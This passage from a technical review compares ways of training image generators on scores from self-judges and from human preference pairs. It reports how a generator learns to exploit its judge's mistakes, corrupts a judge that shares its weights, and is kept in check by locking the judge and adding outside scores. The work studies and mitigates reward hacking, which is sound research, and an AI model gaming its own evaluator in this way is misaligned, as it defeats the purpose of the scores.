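With the frozen question-answering judge, the self-scores rose and the panel's scores fell in all five runs. The GenEval score fell by 7.6 points from 49.5. Because the judge had not changed, the generator must have moved towards images that the judge overrates. Chen and Pan call this exploitation.

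The judge need not be very bad for this to happen. If a score is the sum of an image's true quality and an unrelated error of the same spread, then on average half of the top-scoring image's lead over the rest of its group is error. Random errors favour different features in different groups, so they partly cancel over thousands of prompts. But if the judge consistently overrates animals that face the viewer, for example, every group with an animal in it pushes the generator towards that pose.

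The resulting images had mistakes in their content. A cat that should have been looking out of a window turned towards the viewer, and a white truck became a van. But the images did not look broken, and the untuned model assigned them probabilities no lower than those of many images it had produced before training.

A small blind study with human raters supports this. Three people compared images from the untuned model with images from the models trained on the question-answering judge, for 100 prompts each. When they had a preference about which image fitted the prompt better, they chose the untuned model's in 67.9% of judgements against the frozen judge's model and 74.1% against the shared judge's model. They showed no clear preference on how well the images were drawn. When raters found the tuned image less faithful, they most often blamed the action or pose, followed by spatial relations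 and the setting. They rarely reported the wrong kind of object.

Apart from this study, the evidence on quality comes from learned scorers and benchmarks. On pairs where the raters had a majority preference, the panel agreed with it 76% of the time, GenEval 70% and DPG-Bench 75%. The drop in quality is therefore well supported, but estimates of its size depend on imperfect measures.

### Rewriting a shared judge

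With the shared question-answering judge, the GenEval score fell by 9.4 points. Exploitation still happens here, because the generator can learn to make images that the judge overrates whether or not the judge changes. So the effect of the changing judge is the difference between the results with the shared and frozen judges.

Chen and Pan measured that difference in two ways. They first subtracted the change in the panel's score from the change in the self-score, measuring both in standard deviations of the untuned model's scores. The gap was between 4.85 and 6.51 in the five runs with a shared judge, and between 1.93 and 2.99 in the five runs with a frozen one. If sharing made no difference, the chance that all five shared-judge runs would have larger gaps than all five frozen-judge runs would be 1 in 252. The shared and frozen denoising judges showed no such separation.

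A wide gap could still mean only that the judge had begun to give higher scores in general, so the second test checks whether it can still rank images. Before training, the researchers assembled 300 prompts, each with one latent that matches it and one that does not. The judge's ranking accuracy is measured by the AUC, the probability that it scores the matching latent higher. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

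The shared judge's AUC fell from 0.812 to a median of 0.630 across five runs, which ended between 0.610 and 0.669. The judge lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. It did worst on near misses, with an AUC of 0.585, but it also became worse at rejecting latents made from noise and latents for a different prompt. The frozen judge stayed at 0.812 because neither its weights nor the test pairs changed.

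This is strong evidence that training the generator damaged the judge. It is less certain how much additional harm the damaged judge did to the images. The extra loss of 1.8 GenEval points is small, given a standard error of about one point for a similar model's five-run average. The effect is clearer in the panel score, which fell by 1.19 with a shared judge and 0.58 with a frozen one in a separate set of runs. The ranges of the five runs did not overlap.

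### A frozen judge becomes outdated

A frozen judge can become less accurate on new images, even though its accuracy on old ones doesn't fall. Chen and Pan call this staleness. They ranked the current generator's images by the frozen judge's scores and by the panel's scores, and the correlation between the two rankings fell from 0.76 at the start to 0.18 after 2,000 steps.

Staleness probably overlaps with exploitation. As training makes the improvements that the judge can recognise correctly, the judge's mistakes account for more of the remaining differences in score between images. A judge that separates good images from bad ones early in training may be nearly useless later for choosing among images that all score highly.

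Chen and Pan tried to correct the drift by updating the judge periodically, in a longer experiment with three seeds and five rounds of 2,000 steps. Between rounds, they trained the judge on the generator's current images and froze it again. The labels came from the judge itself, so they contained its existing mistakes. After the first update, the judge's agreement with the panel recovered to a peak of 0.50, but after the fourth it reached only 0.19. Agreement also fell again within each round.

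In *ImageRSI*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) update a judge more cautiously. Their generator stays frozen, and the system improves its images by revising prompts. A model annotates selected images with scores and reasons, and the judge learns from these annotations between rounds. The labels do not depend on whether the old judge accepted an image, and a new judge must pass an evaluation before it is used. However, the researchers only propose repeating this cycle, so their experiments do not show whether the judge would stay accurate over many rounds.

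### Why a penalty for moving away did not suffice

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and the reference model in DPO comes from a similar penalty. The main experiments in the capture study did not use one. In a separate test, Chen and Pan added it to training with the shared question-answering judge and tried seven penalty strengths, with five runs at each.

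The goal was to find a setting that raised the self-score by at least 1.9 without lowering the panel's score by more than 0.17. The 1.9 is the gain in a comparison run that used a locked judge and occasional outside scores, and the 0.17 allows for random variation.

| Strength of penalty | Gain in self-score | Change in panel score | Runs that met the first target | Runs that met the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
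| 0 | 3.89 | −1.19 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.3 | 2.39 | −0.64 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.76 | −0.48 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.7 | 1.41 | −0.38 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 1.0 | 0.69 | −0.07 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

No run met both criteria at any penalty strength. The panel's score fell under a weak penalty, and a strong penalty prevented most of the learning. The comparison run gained 1.9, while the panel's score changed by only −0.03.

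Chen and Pan explain that the untuned model could already have produced many of the images that the judge overrates, so the generator does not have to move far from it to make more of them. A penalty on distance discourages a step towards such images no more than an equally large step towards better ones.

A rising self-score is a doubtful measure of learning when the judge is shared, because part of the rise comes from changes in the judge itself. The researchers also did not test the penalty with a locked judge, so the penalty might still help once rewriting has stopped.

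### Locking the judge and adding outside scores

The repair keeps the question-answering judge and adds a small number of scores from outside the model. It works as follows:

1. For the first 250 steps, the judge shares its weights with the generator. Then the method saves a copy of the judge and uses only this locked copy for scoring.
2. The locked judge scores each image four times: once as it is, and three times with 25%, 50% and 75% noise mixed into the latent. The four scores add up to the image's self-score, which the method standardises within the group of 12.
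3. The generator's current weights can still act as a judge. For each image, the method subtracts the locked judge's score from the score these weights would give. A large positive gap $h$ suggests that the current weights have started to overrate the image.
4. When a running average of the squared gaps is high compared with recent steps, the method decodes the three images with the largest gaps. The panel of HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward then scores them.
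5. The outside scores replace the self-scores of these three images. The method also uses them to correct the other nine.

In the main setting, the threshold in step 4 is low enough that about a quarter of the steps use the panel. Each of those steps involves the panel for three of its 12 images, which is about 1 in 16 of all images.

The panel and the self-judge use different scales, so the method converts each outside score by its rank. An image that beats 84% of the untuned model's images on the panel gets a score of 1.0, because 84% of a standard normal distribution lies below 1. The correction for the other nine images is a straight line fitted to recent differences between outside scores and self-scores:

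$$\hat\delta(h) = b_0 + b_1 h$$

In the experiments, $b_1$ was negative. If $b_0$ is 0.1 and $b_1$ is −0.5, a gap of 1.2 lowers an image's self-score by 0.5, so a score of 0.8 becomes 0.3. The scores therefore fall most for the images that the current weights overrate most, even if the panel never saw them.

Locking the judge removed 89% of the additional gap that sharing had caused between self-scores and panel scores. The panel's score still fell by 0.54, almost as much as with a judge frozen from the beginning (0.58). Locking stops changes to the judge, but the generator can still exploit it, which is why the method needs outside scores. The similar figures also raise doubts about the warm-up in step 1. Chen and Pan include it so that the judge can follow the generator's early changes, but it did not clearly improve the panel's score and lowered the judge's AUC by 0.056.

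### Results on Scale-RAE and Show-o2

Chen and Pan also tested the repair on Show-o2, a unified model of about 1.5 billion parameters with a different design and much better starting scores. In the table, GenEval and DPG-Bench are both scored out of 100. The last column gives the training time per step on Scale-RAE.

| Training | Scale-RAE, GenEval | Scale-RAE, DPG-Bench | Show-o2, GenEval | Show-o2, DPG-Bench | Seconds per step |
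|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 49.5 | 76.9 | 73.0 | 85.0 | – |
| Locked judge, no outside scores | 44.9 | 74.5 | 69.4 | 82.1 | 2.51 |
| Panel scores every image | 51.5 | 77.8 | 74.3 | 85.2 | 7.43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL scores every image | 56.0 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 85.9 | 10.38 |
| Locked judge, panel scores 1 in 16 | 54.4 | 78.3 | 75.5 | 85.5 | 2.64 |
| The same, with noised versions | 58.5 | 80.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 | 2.88 |
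| Full method | 60.2 | 81.3 | 79.2 | 86.5 | 2.91 |

Both models got worse when trained without outside scores, even though the judge was kept fixed. The full method clearly improved both models over their untuned versions. It also beat training in which Qwen2.5-VL, a separate model that interprets images, judged every finished image, and it took less than a third of the time. On Show-o2, its advantage in DPG-Bench was only 0.6 points and barely reached statistical significance.

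Scoring the noised versions raised GenEval by 4.1 points on Scale-RAE, while choosing the images by drift and applying the correction together added another 1.7. Chen and Pan suggest that an image that matches its prompt at several noise levels leaves less room for exploitation. They did not test this scoring without outside scores, so it is unclear how much protection it gives by itself.

Choosing by drift mattered more when outside scores were scarce. With only 1 image in 64 going to the panel, Scale-RAE scored 53.5 on GenEval with the full method and 50.1 with a fixed schedule. Show-o2 scored 75.6 with the full method and 72.6 with the fixed schedule, which was slightly below the untuned model's score.

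Too much outside scoring can make results worse. When the judge scored only finished images, Scale-RAE did best with 1 image in 16 going to the panel. GenEval fell to 53.1 with 1 in 4, and to 51.5 when the panel replaced the self-judge and scored every image. In that last case the panel's score rose by 1.39, four times as much as with the full method, so the generator had most likely begun to exploit the panel's mistakes. External scorers also have flaws, so they are safest in training when they supply only a small part of the scores.

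In the human study, raters preferred the full method over training on Qwen2.5-VL's scores in 61.1% of decided judgements on fit to the prompt, but there was no clear difference in how well the images were drawn. The study did not compare the repaired model with the untuned one. The experiment that separates exploitation from rewriting was run only on Scale-RAE. On Show-o2, the researchers tested whether quality falls without outside scores and whether the repair prevents the fall.

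### Random mistakes and systematic habits

The repair uses outside scores to address consistent mistakes, which should do more damage than random ones. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests both kinds directly. The critic is a separate, fixed model, Qwen3-VL-32B, so the experiment doesn't test a self-judge, but it does show what a generator learns from a judge's mistakes over several rounds.

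In the kind of training that UniEvo-VL uses, the generator learns from a critic's revised prompts. Suppose the prompt is "four brown monkeys" and the image shows three. The prompt already specifies the right number, so the critic writes a fuller description and adds unrequested details, such as a mossy log or golden evening light. The median prompt grew from 10 words to between 22 and 25, and 59% to 74% of the revisions added a setting or lighting. The generator then learns these additions along with the correction.

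The method that Li and colleagues propose, Hindsight Twins, cancels the additions. The critic writes its description with a gap where the mistake was. Filling the gap with "four" gives the revised prompt $r$, and filling it with "three" gives a twin $\tilde r$ that describes the failed image. For an original prompt $c$, the generator's training target is

$$v^* = v(c) + \lambda w\,\big[v(r) - v(\tilde r)\big]$$

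Here $v$ is the teacher's prediction for the same noisy image under each prompt. $\lambda$ sets the correction's strength, and $w$ gives more weight to high noise levels, where the image's layout forms. Both descriptions contain the mossy log, so it largely cancels out in the difference. The twin acts as a negative prompt based on the model's own mistake.

Changing one word can still alter how the text encoder represents the words around it, so Li and colleagues copy the encodings of all the other words from one prompt to the other.

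To create a systematic habit, they told the critic to describe every scene in warm sunset light, without changing how it diagnosed mistakes. The table shows Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after six rounds:

| Training | GenEval2 | Images in sunset light |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 19.6 | 2.2% |
| Revised prompt alone | 19.4 | 82.1% |
| Revised prompt against the user's prompt edited to match the failed image | 16.0 | 99.6% |
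| Hindsight Twins | 30.2 | 2.4% |

The method in the third row also subtracts a description of the failed image, but in the user's words. The critic's additions appear on only one side of the comparison, so they remain in the training target. When the teacher takes over the student's weights after each round, a tendency in the teacher carries over to the next student and then to the next teacher. In this setup, the method produced sunset light in 98% of images within two rounds.

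To test random mistakes, Li and colleagues replaced some of the critiques with ones written for other failed images. With Hindsight Twins, the GenEval2 score, averaged over two seeds, fell from 30.9 to 30.4 when 25% of the critiques were wrong, and to 28.4 when 50% were wrong. Even with half the critiques wrong, about 78% of the improvement over the untuned model remained, so the random mistakes mostly, but not entirely, cancelled out.

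A critique of the wrong image is also a mild mistake, because it pushes the model in an unrelated direction and many such pushes average out. A preference pair with the wrong label pushes the model in exactly the opposite direction from the correct label, so the result doesn't show that preference training would tolerate as many wrong labels.

The sunset experiment also shows how a benchmark can miss a drift in style. GenEval2 checks objects, counts, attributes and relations, and does not penalise unrequested lighting. With FLUX.2-klein and a critic that favoured the look of old film, the method in the third row scored 28.5, against 23.5 for the untuned model and 24.4 for Hindsight Twins, but 94% of its images looked like old photographs.

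### From scores to preference pairs

Exploitation and staleness should also occur with preference pairs, because both depend on how the judge ranks images. Suppose a developer scores eight images for the same prompt with the frozen question-answering judge from the capture study, then pairs the best-scoring image with the worst-scoring one, as SAIL does. If scores and quality are normally distributed and the judge's correlations with the panel also hold among images for the same prompt, the winner would actually be better in about 98% of pairs at the start of training and about 65% at the end, when roughly a third of the losers would be false negatives.

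Rewriting would have a similar effect. On the 300 test pairs, the shared judge's error rate rose from 19% to 37%. By the formula for wrong labels, at zero margin this increase would reduce the average push towards the better image from 0.31 to 0.13.

Preference training may reach this point more slowly. GRPO generates and scores new images at each of its 2,000 steps, so the generator can keep following the judge's mistakes. SAIL scores its images before each round and ran for only a few rounds. SRUM stores all its scores from a frozen judge before training begins, which prevents rewriting and gives the generator little chance to exploit the judge. In SAIL and SRUM, the judge's mistakes still enter the training data, but training cannot expose new ones during a round.

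SAIL's self-judge is based on noise errors, so the most similar judge in the capture study is the denoising judge. Training on the denoising judge made the images for a prompt much more alike but hardly changed the GenEval score. SAIL's images also became more alike when He and colleagues left out the human pairs. These results suggest that judges based on noise errors tend to reduce variety, whereas question-answering judges lead to mistakes in content.

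This comparison is an inference. The denoising judge rewards low error directly, which favours the images the model already produces most readily, whereas SAIL subtracts the reference model's error, which removes much of that advantage. The symptoms also match only partly, because SAIL's scores became inflated while the denoising judge's barely rose.

Stranges and Yang (2026), in *What Is Missing*, compared fixed and moving judges on actual preference pairs, but with a language model. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with online DPO, in which the current model writes the answers for each new pair. The judge describes what is missing from each answer, and the answer most similar to its own description wins, on the assumption that little is missing from it. The fixed judge was the frozen reference model, and the moving judge was the model in training.

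An outside model, GPT-4o-mini, then compared the trained models with the original on 1,000 prompts. The model trained with the fixed judge won 52.0% of its comparisons, the one trained with the moving judge won 51.3%, and the one trained on random labels won 49.9%. Stranges and Yang report that the differences are not statistically significant.

The models had probably changed too little for a drifting judge to matter. The DPO loss fell by only 0.0059 during training with the fixed judge and by 0.0033 with the moving judge. If the loss started at 0.69, as it does when the trained and reference models are identical, even the larger drop corresponds to an average margin of about 0.01. The moving judge shares its weights with the model being trained, so it probably changed very little too, and this experiment cannot show whether moving judges are safe for preference pairs.

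## How the methods compare with direct preference optimisation

Most of the comparisons with Diffusion-DPO described so far come from researchers who developed a competing method. They chose the prompts, scorers and settings, and some also trained the Diffusion-DPO baseline. Their results may well be right, but most of the experiments change several things at once.

### What a fair test keeps the same

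To test whether self-generated losers are better than images that people rejected, a researcher could take a set of human-labelled pairs and replace only the losers with the generator's own images. Both training runs would start from the same generator and use the same loss, reference model, number of human choices and computing budget, including the time spent generating images. Both trained models would then produce images at the same guidance scale, and people, or scorers that had not learned from the training data, would judge the results.

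The usual comparisons with Diffusion-DPO differ from this in several ways:

| Method | Differences from Diffusion-DPO besides the losers |
|---|---|
| SPIN-Diffusion | New reference model every round, extra computation for generating images |
| SSPO | Reference model drawn from earlier checkpoints, a rule that sometimes replaces DPO with SFT |
| SAIL | Partly self-generated winners, 6% of the human pairs, several rounds of training |
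| RealAlign | Photographs as winners, a different loss in the first stage, only 512 pairs |
| TDPO | A cap on the error for the wrong prompt, baseline scores taken from another paper |

The first round of SPIN-Diffusion comes closest to a fair comparison. Its reference model is still the untuned SD1.5, so it uses the Diffusion-DPO loss with the same winners but a generated image as the loser. After this round, the Diffusion-DPO model that Yuan and colleagues trained themselves scored higher than SPIN-Diffusion on PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward, and lower only on the aesthetic score. The two models may have trained for different lengths of time, but SPIN-Diffusion's later lead probably comes largely from the additional rounds.

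### An independent test of two self-play models

In May 2026, researchers at Boston University and two other universities published *Towards General Preference Alignment*, which tests the released SPIN-Diffusion and SSPO checkpoints. They developed neither method but were proposing their own, Nash preference optimisation.

The comparison also includes an online version of Diffusion-DPO. The standard version trains offline, on a fixed set of human-labelled pairs. In the online version, the current model generates eight images for each prompt, using only 10 denoising steps to save time. Five scorers rank the images, and those with the best and worst average ranks become the winner and the loser. Online Diffusion-DPO therefore also trains on self-generated losers, but external scorers choose them.

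The table shows the percentage of Pick-a-Pic test prompts for which each scorer gave a higher score to the tuned model's image than to the untuned SD1.5's. The last column is the average of the other five.

| Training of SD1.5 | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | CLIP score | Aesthetic score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human-chosen winners | 73.4 | 80.7 | 74.9 | 56.3 | 71.7 | 71.4 |
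| Diffusion-DPO on human pairs | 73.3 | 69.8 | 61.7 | 57.1 | 63.4 | 65.1 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 3 | 81.3 | 77.4 | 69.9 | 44.7 | 85.4 | 71.7 |
| SSPO | 82.7 | 84.5 | 75.3 | 55.0 | 80.6 | 75.6 |
| Online Diffusion-DPO | 77.4 | 82.5 | 81.0 | 60.0 | 73.4 | 74.8 |
| Nash preference optimisation | 81.6 | 84.6 | 85.1 | 60.3 | 80.8 | 78.5 |

The paper also gives average scores for some of these models:

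| Training of SD1.5 | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | CLIP score | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 20.68 | 26.74 | 0.05 | 33.23 | 5.51 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 3 | 21.43 | 27.65 | 0.45 | 32.54 | 5.97 |
| SSPO | 21.40 | 27.80 | 0.54 | 33.93 | 5.81 |
| Online Diffusion-DPO | 21.26 | 27.79 | 0.69 | 34.62 | 5.75 |
| Nash preference optimisation | 21.48 | 28.02 | 0.89 | 34.61 | 5.88 |

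Both self-play models beat the standard Diffusion-DPO on every scorer except the CLIP score. But SFT on the human-chosen winners, which uses no losers, did about as well as SPIN-Diffusion. SPIN-Diffusion led SFT on PickScore and the aesthetic score and trailed on the other three. Yuan and colleagues had also found that most of its advantage over SFT was on those two scorers. Without the aesthetic score, which does not use the prompt, SPIN-Diffusion's average falls to 68.3%, three points below SFT's.

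SPIN-Diffusion also seems to have made the images match their prompts less closely. By CLIP score, it lost to the untuned SD1.5 on more than half of the Pick-a-Pic prompts and won only 39% of the time on PartiPrompts. SSPO did not have this problem and beat SFT on four of the five scorers, so it is the better independent evidence that self-generated losers can help.

SSPO and online Diffusion-DPO performed almost equally. SSPO's average was 0.8 points higher on the Pick-a-Pic and HPSv2 prompts and 1.9 points lower on PartiPrompts. However, no people judged the images, and the five scorers used to grade the models were also used to choose the training pairs for online Diffusion-DPO and Nash preference optimisation, which gives those two methods an advantage.

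The paper's SDXL experiments include neither self-play checkpoint. This gap is important because SDXL's own images are often better than the Pick-a-Pic winners.

### What Nash preference optimisation changes

People sometimes prefer image A to B, B to C and C to A. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent such a cycle because it gives every image a single score. Nash preference optimisation instead measures how often an image would be preferred to the current model's other images. Its goal is a Nash equilibrium, a model that no competitor would beat more than half the time, after a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Training approaches this goal by having the model compete with its previous version.

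In practice, the method changes only the reference term in online Diffusion-DPO. Let $\Delta$ be a model's noise error on the loser minus its error on the winner. The loss is

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\kappa\,[\Delta_\theta - \gamma\,\Delta_{\text{ref}} - (1-\gamma)\,\Delta_{\text{prev}}]\big)$$

where "ref" marks the fixed reference model and "prev" the previous version of the model in training. With $\gamma = 1$ this is online Diffusion-DPO, and with $\gamma = 0$ the model is compared only with its previous version.

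Suppose that $\Delta$ is 0.0018 for the model in training, 0.0010 for the fixed reference and 0.0016 for the previous version, and that $\kappa$ is 5,000. With $\gamma = 1$ the margin is 4 and the pair has a weight of 0.02, so it hardly affects training. With $\gamma = 0$ the margin is 1 and the weight is 0.27. The main experiments use $\gamma = 0.5$, which gives a weight of 0.08. The pair then remains useful for longer than with $\gamma = 1$, while the fixed reference still limits how far the model can move.

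On SD1.5, changing $\gamma$ from 1 to 0.5 raised PickScore from 21.26 to 21.48 and ImageReward from 0.69 to 0.89. At $\gamma = 1/9$, the scores were 21.29 and 0.81. All versions made their pairs the same way, so these gains came from the reference model. SPIN-Diffusion also updates its reference model, so part of its lead over the standard Diffusion-DPO may also come from this.

The experiments don't show that circular preferences matter. Average ranks place the eight images for each prompt in a single order, so the preferences can't be circular.

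### Better training on the same human pairs

Researchers have also improved the way Diffusion-DPO learns from human-labelled pairs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, start from the observation that most random changes to an image make it look unrealistic, while a few turn it into another believable picture. Diffusion-DPO measures noise errors in the same way in all directions. Their method, APO, replaces the squared error with

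$$R(\delta) = \|\delta\|^2 + \lambda\,\|J^\top\delta\|^2$$

Here $\delta$ is the error in the noise prediction, and the Jacobian matrix $J$ describes how the reference model's prediction changes with small changes in the noisy image. Errors are weighted more heavily in directions where the prediction changes quickly, because those directions tend to lead away from realistic images. With $\lambda = 0.8$, an error in a direction with sensitivity 2 has a weight of $1 + 0.8 \times 2^2 = 4.2$, compared with about 1 in an insensitive direction. Computing the full matrix would take too much computing power, so the method estimates its effect from one extra prediction per image, made after adding a tiny random change to the noisy image.

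All the tuned models in the table started from SD1.5 and used Pick-a-Pic. The scores are for the HPSv2 prompts.

| Model | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIP score | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 21.037 | 0.173 | 33.26 | 5.25 |
| SFT on the winners | 21.738 | 0.516 | 33.57 | 5.80 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.551 | 0.343 | 35.41 | 5.42 |
| APO | 22.014 | 0.689 | 35.87 | 5.81 |

APO raised PickScore by 0.98, nearly twice Diffusion-DPO's gain of 0.51. It took about 113 GPU-hours instead of 206, mainly because it needed 900 steps rather than about 2,000. For SDXL, Wang and colleagues asked 40 people to compare images from the untuned model, Diffusion-DPO and APO. They preferred APO in 78% of comparisons on realism and 76% on aesthetics.

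Wang and colleagues did not test SPIN-Diffusion or SSPO, but their results can be roughly compared with those in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, where the untuned SD1.5 has almost the same PickScore on these prompts (21.05). *Towards General Preference Alignment* reports 21.92 for SPIN-Diffusion and 21.88 for SSPO, slightly below APO's 22.01. The untuned model's ImageReward differs by 0.10 between the two papers, so the set-ups are not identical. The figures therefore do not establish which method is best, but they give no reason to think that self-generated losers beat good training on human pairs.

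*ToPO* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) changes which parts of an image pair the model learns from, without requiring additional labels. Suppose the prompt asks for a robot with the number 42 on its chest, and one image wins because its number is legible. Diffusion-DPO spreads this preference over the whole image, including the background. ToPO adds the same noise to both images, has the frozen reference model denoise them, and gives more weight to the regions and time steps where that model's errors on the two images differ. It also uses the network's cross-attention, which links words to image regions, to favour differences relevant to the prompt.

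One of their comparisons with Diffusion-DPO is unusually well controlled. Both methods had the same starting model, data order, number of steps and other training settings, and the researchers ran each of them three times:

| Training | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, Diffusion-DPO | 20.93 | 0.259 | 0.25 | 27.61 |
| SD1.5, ToPO | 21.55 | 0.290 | 0.81 | 28.37 |
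| SDXL, Diffusion-DPO | 22.29 | 0.300 | 0.93 | 28.99 |
| SDXL, ToPO | 22.25 | 0.314 | 1.03 | 29.50 |

The SD1.5 result overstates ToPO's improvement. Both runs started from an SFT model with a PickScore of 21.18, and Diffusion-DPO lowered that score. About 40% of ToPO's lead comes from this decline. On SDXL, the gains were smaller, and Diffusion-DPO had a slightly higher PickScore. In a blind study on SDXL, 16 participants still preferred ToPO overall in 63.3% of comparisons with Diffusion-DPO.

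On SD1.5, Wang et al. and Xu et al. both measured a higher PickScore for SFT on the winners than for Diffusion-DPO. A new method can therefore beat the original Diffusion-DPO on this generator without beating SFT, let alone the best available training on human pairs. On SDXL, which is a harder test, Xu et al. found that SFT lowered PickScore from 21.87 to 21.48, while Diffusion-DPO raised it to 22.26.

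### Human choices that remain in the data

Discarding the rejected images in Pick-a-Pic saves SPIN-Diffusion and SSPO no labelling work, because a user still had to choose each winner. A fair comparison with Diffusion-DPO would count each winner as one human choice, the same as a labelled pair.

Online Diffusion-DPO needs no new labels, but its scorers, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward, were together trained on about 1.5 million human comparisons. The standard method uses 851,293 pairs from Pick-a-Pic. Once the scorers exist, a developer can use them on any number of new images without further labelling. But the Online Diffusion-DPO result does not show that a generator can improve with less human judgement. SAIL's experiments are more relevant to that question because they reduce the number of labelled pairs and do not use an external scorer in the main method.

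### How the choice of scorer changes the ranking

PickScore was trained on the choices of Pick-a-Pic users, and so were most of these methods. In the independent test, SFT and Diffusion-DPO on human pairs were nearly tied on PickScore, at 73.4% and 73.3%. On ImageReward, which was trained on other annotators' judgments, SFT led by 13 points. SPIN-Diffusion was eight points ahead of SFT on PickScore but five points behind on ImageReward, so the ranking of these three methods depends on the metric.

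Every method trained on Pick-a-Pic benefits from the shared data, so this advantage matters most in comparisons with methods that use other images, such as RealAlign, which uses photographs.

### The cost of generating losers

Diffusion-DPO makes four noise predictions for each pair, two with the model being trained and two with the reference model. It also computes gradients for two of them, which roughly doubles the work. Online Diffusion-DPO first generates eight images in 10 steps each, which takes 80 predictions, or 160 with guidance. Generating the images therefore takes at least ten times as much computation as training on the pair. SPIN-Diffusion generates only one image per pair, which takes about 100 predictions at 50 steps with guidance, but it can store the image and use it more than once.

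Giving Diffusion-DPO the same amount of computation would not necessarily close the gap. In the Negative Preference Optimisation experiments, longer training on the same human pairs raised the scores at first and then lowered them. The extra computation might help more if it were used for a better method such as APO, or to generate several images for a user and show the best one. Comparisons that report only training steps leave out these alternatives.

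### Generated pairs on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3

Newer generators such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 use rectified flow, in which the path from noise to image is nearly straight. *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this property in a method called PNAPO. The generator itself makes two images for each of 20,000 prompts, and HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2, ranks one as the winner and the other as the loser.

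The method also stores the random noise $x_T$ from which the generator made each image $x_0$. During training, it mixes the image with that noise:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_T$$

When a generator makes its own training images, the noise each image started from can be stored and reused in training. This keeps the training examples close to the path the generator took from noise to image. Diffusion-DPO mixes in new random noise, which the generator might have turned into a completely different image. Public preference datasets usually contain only the finished pictures, so the original noise is not available to reuse.

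A second change adjusts the strength of the training by making $\beta$ larger for pairs with a wide score gap and halving it as training proceeds. The table shows median scores on 3,200 prompts from the HPSv2 benchmark, and GenEval results.

| Model | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, untuned | 22.95 | 30.50 | 1.175 | 0.65 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 22.97 | 30.84 | 1.185 | 0.66 |
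| PNAPO | 23.19 | 31.71 | 1.217 | 0.69 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, untuned | 22.68 | 30.75 | 1.306 | 0.68 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 22.74 | 31.13 | 1.353 | 0.69 |
| PNAPO | 22.85 | 31.62 | 1.387 | 0.73 |

The training pairs were selected using HPSv2.1, so its scores are the weakest evidence here, but GenEval scores also improved. On FLUX, adding the stored noise to Diffusion-DPO raised PickScore from 22.97 to 23.06, and adjusting $\beta$ raised it to 23.19. Lu and colleagues report that training took one-twelfth of Diffusion-DPO's GPU-hours. Generating the 40,000 images requires another two million denoising steps, which a developer with a ready-made dataset would not need.

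This experiment shows that generated pairs can improve newer models, but not whether they are better than human pairs. The ablation turns Diffusion-DPO into PNAPO one component at a time, so the baseline was most likely trained on the same generated pairs. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, RealAlign beat Diffusion-DPO trained on human pairs, including in a small human study. But RealAlign also had better winners, so neither experiment tests the effect of changing only the losers.

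The human evaluation of PNAPO was small as well. Ten participants each compared 20 pairs of images generated with FLUX. They preferred PNAPO in 72% of comparisons on visual appeal, 56% overall and 52% on fit to the prompt. With 200 comparisons, 52% is indistinguishable from an even split.
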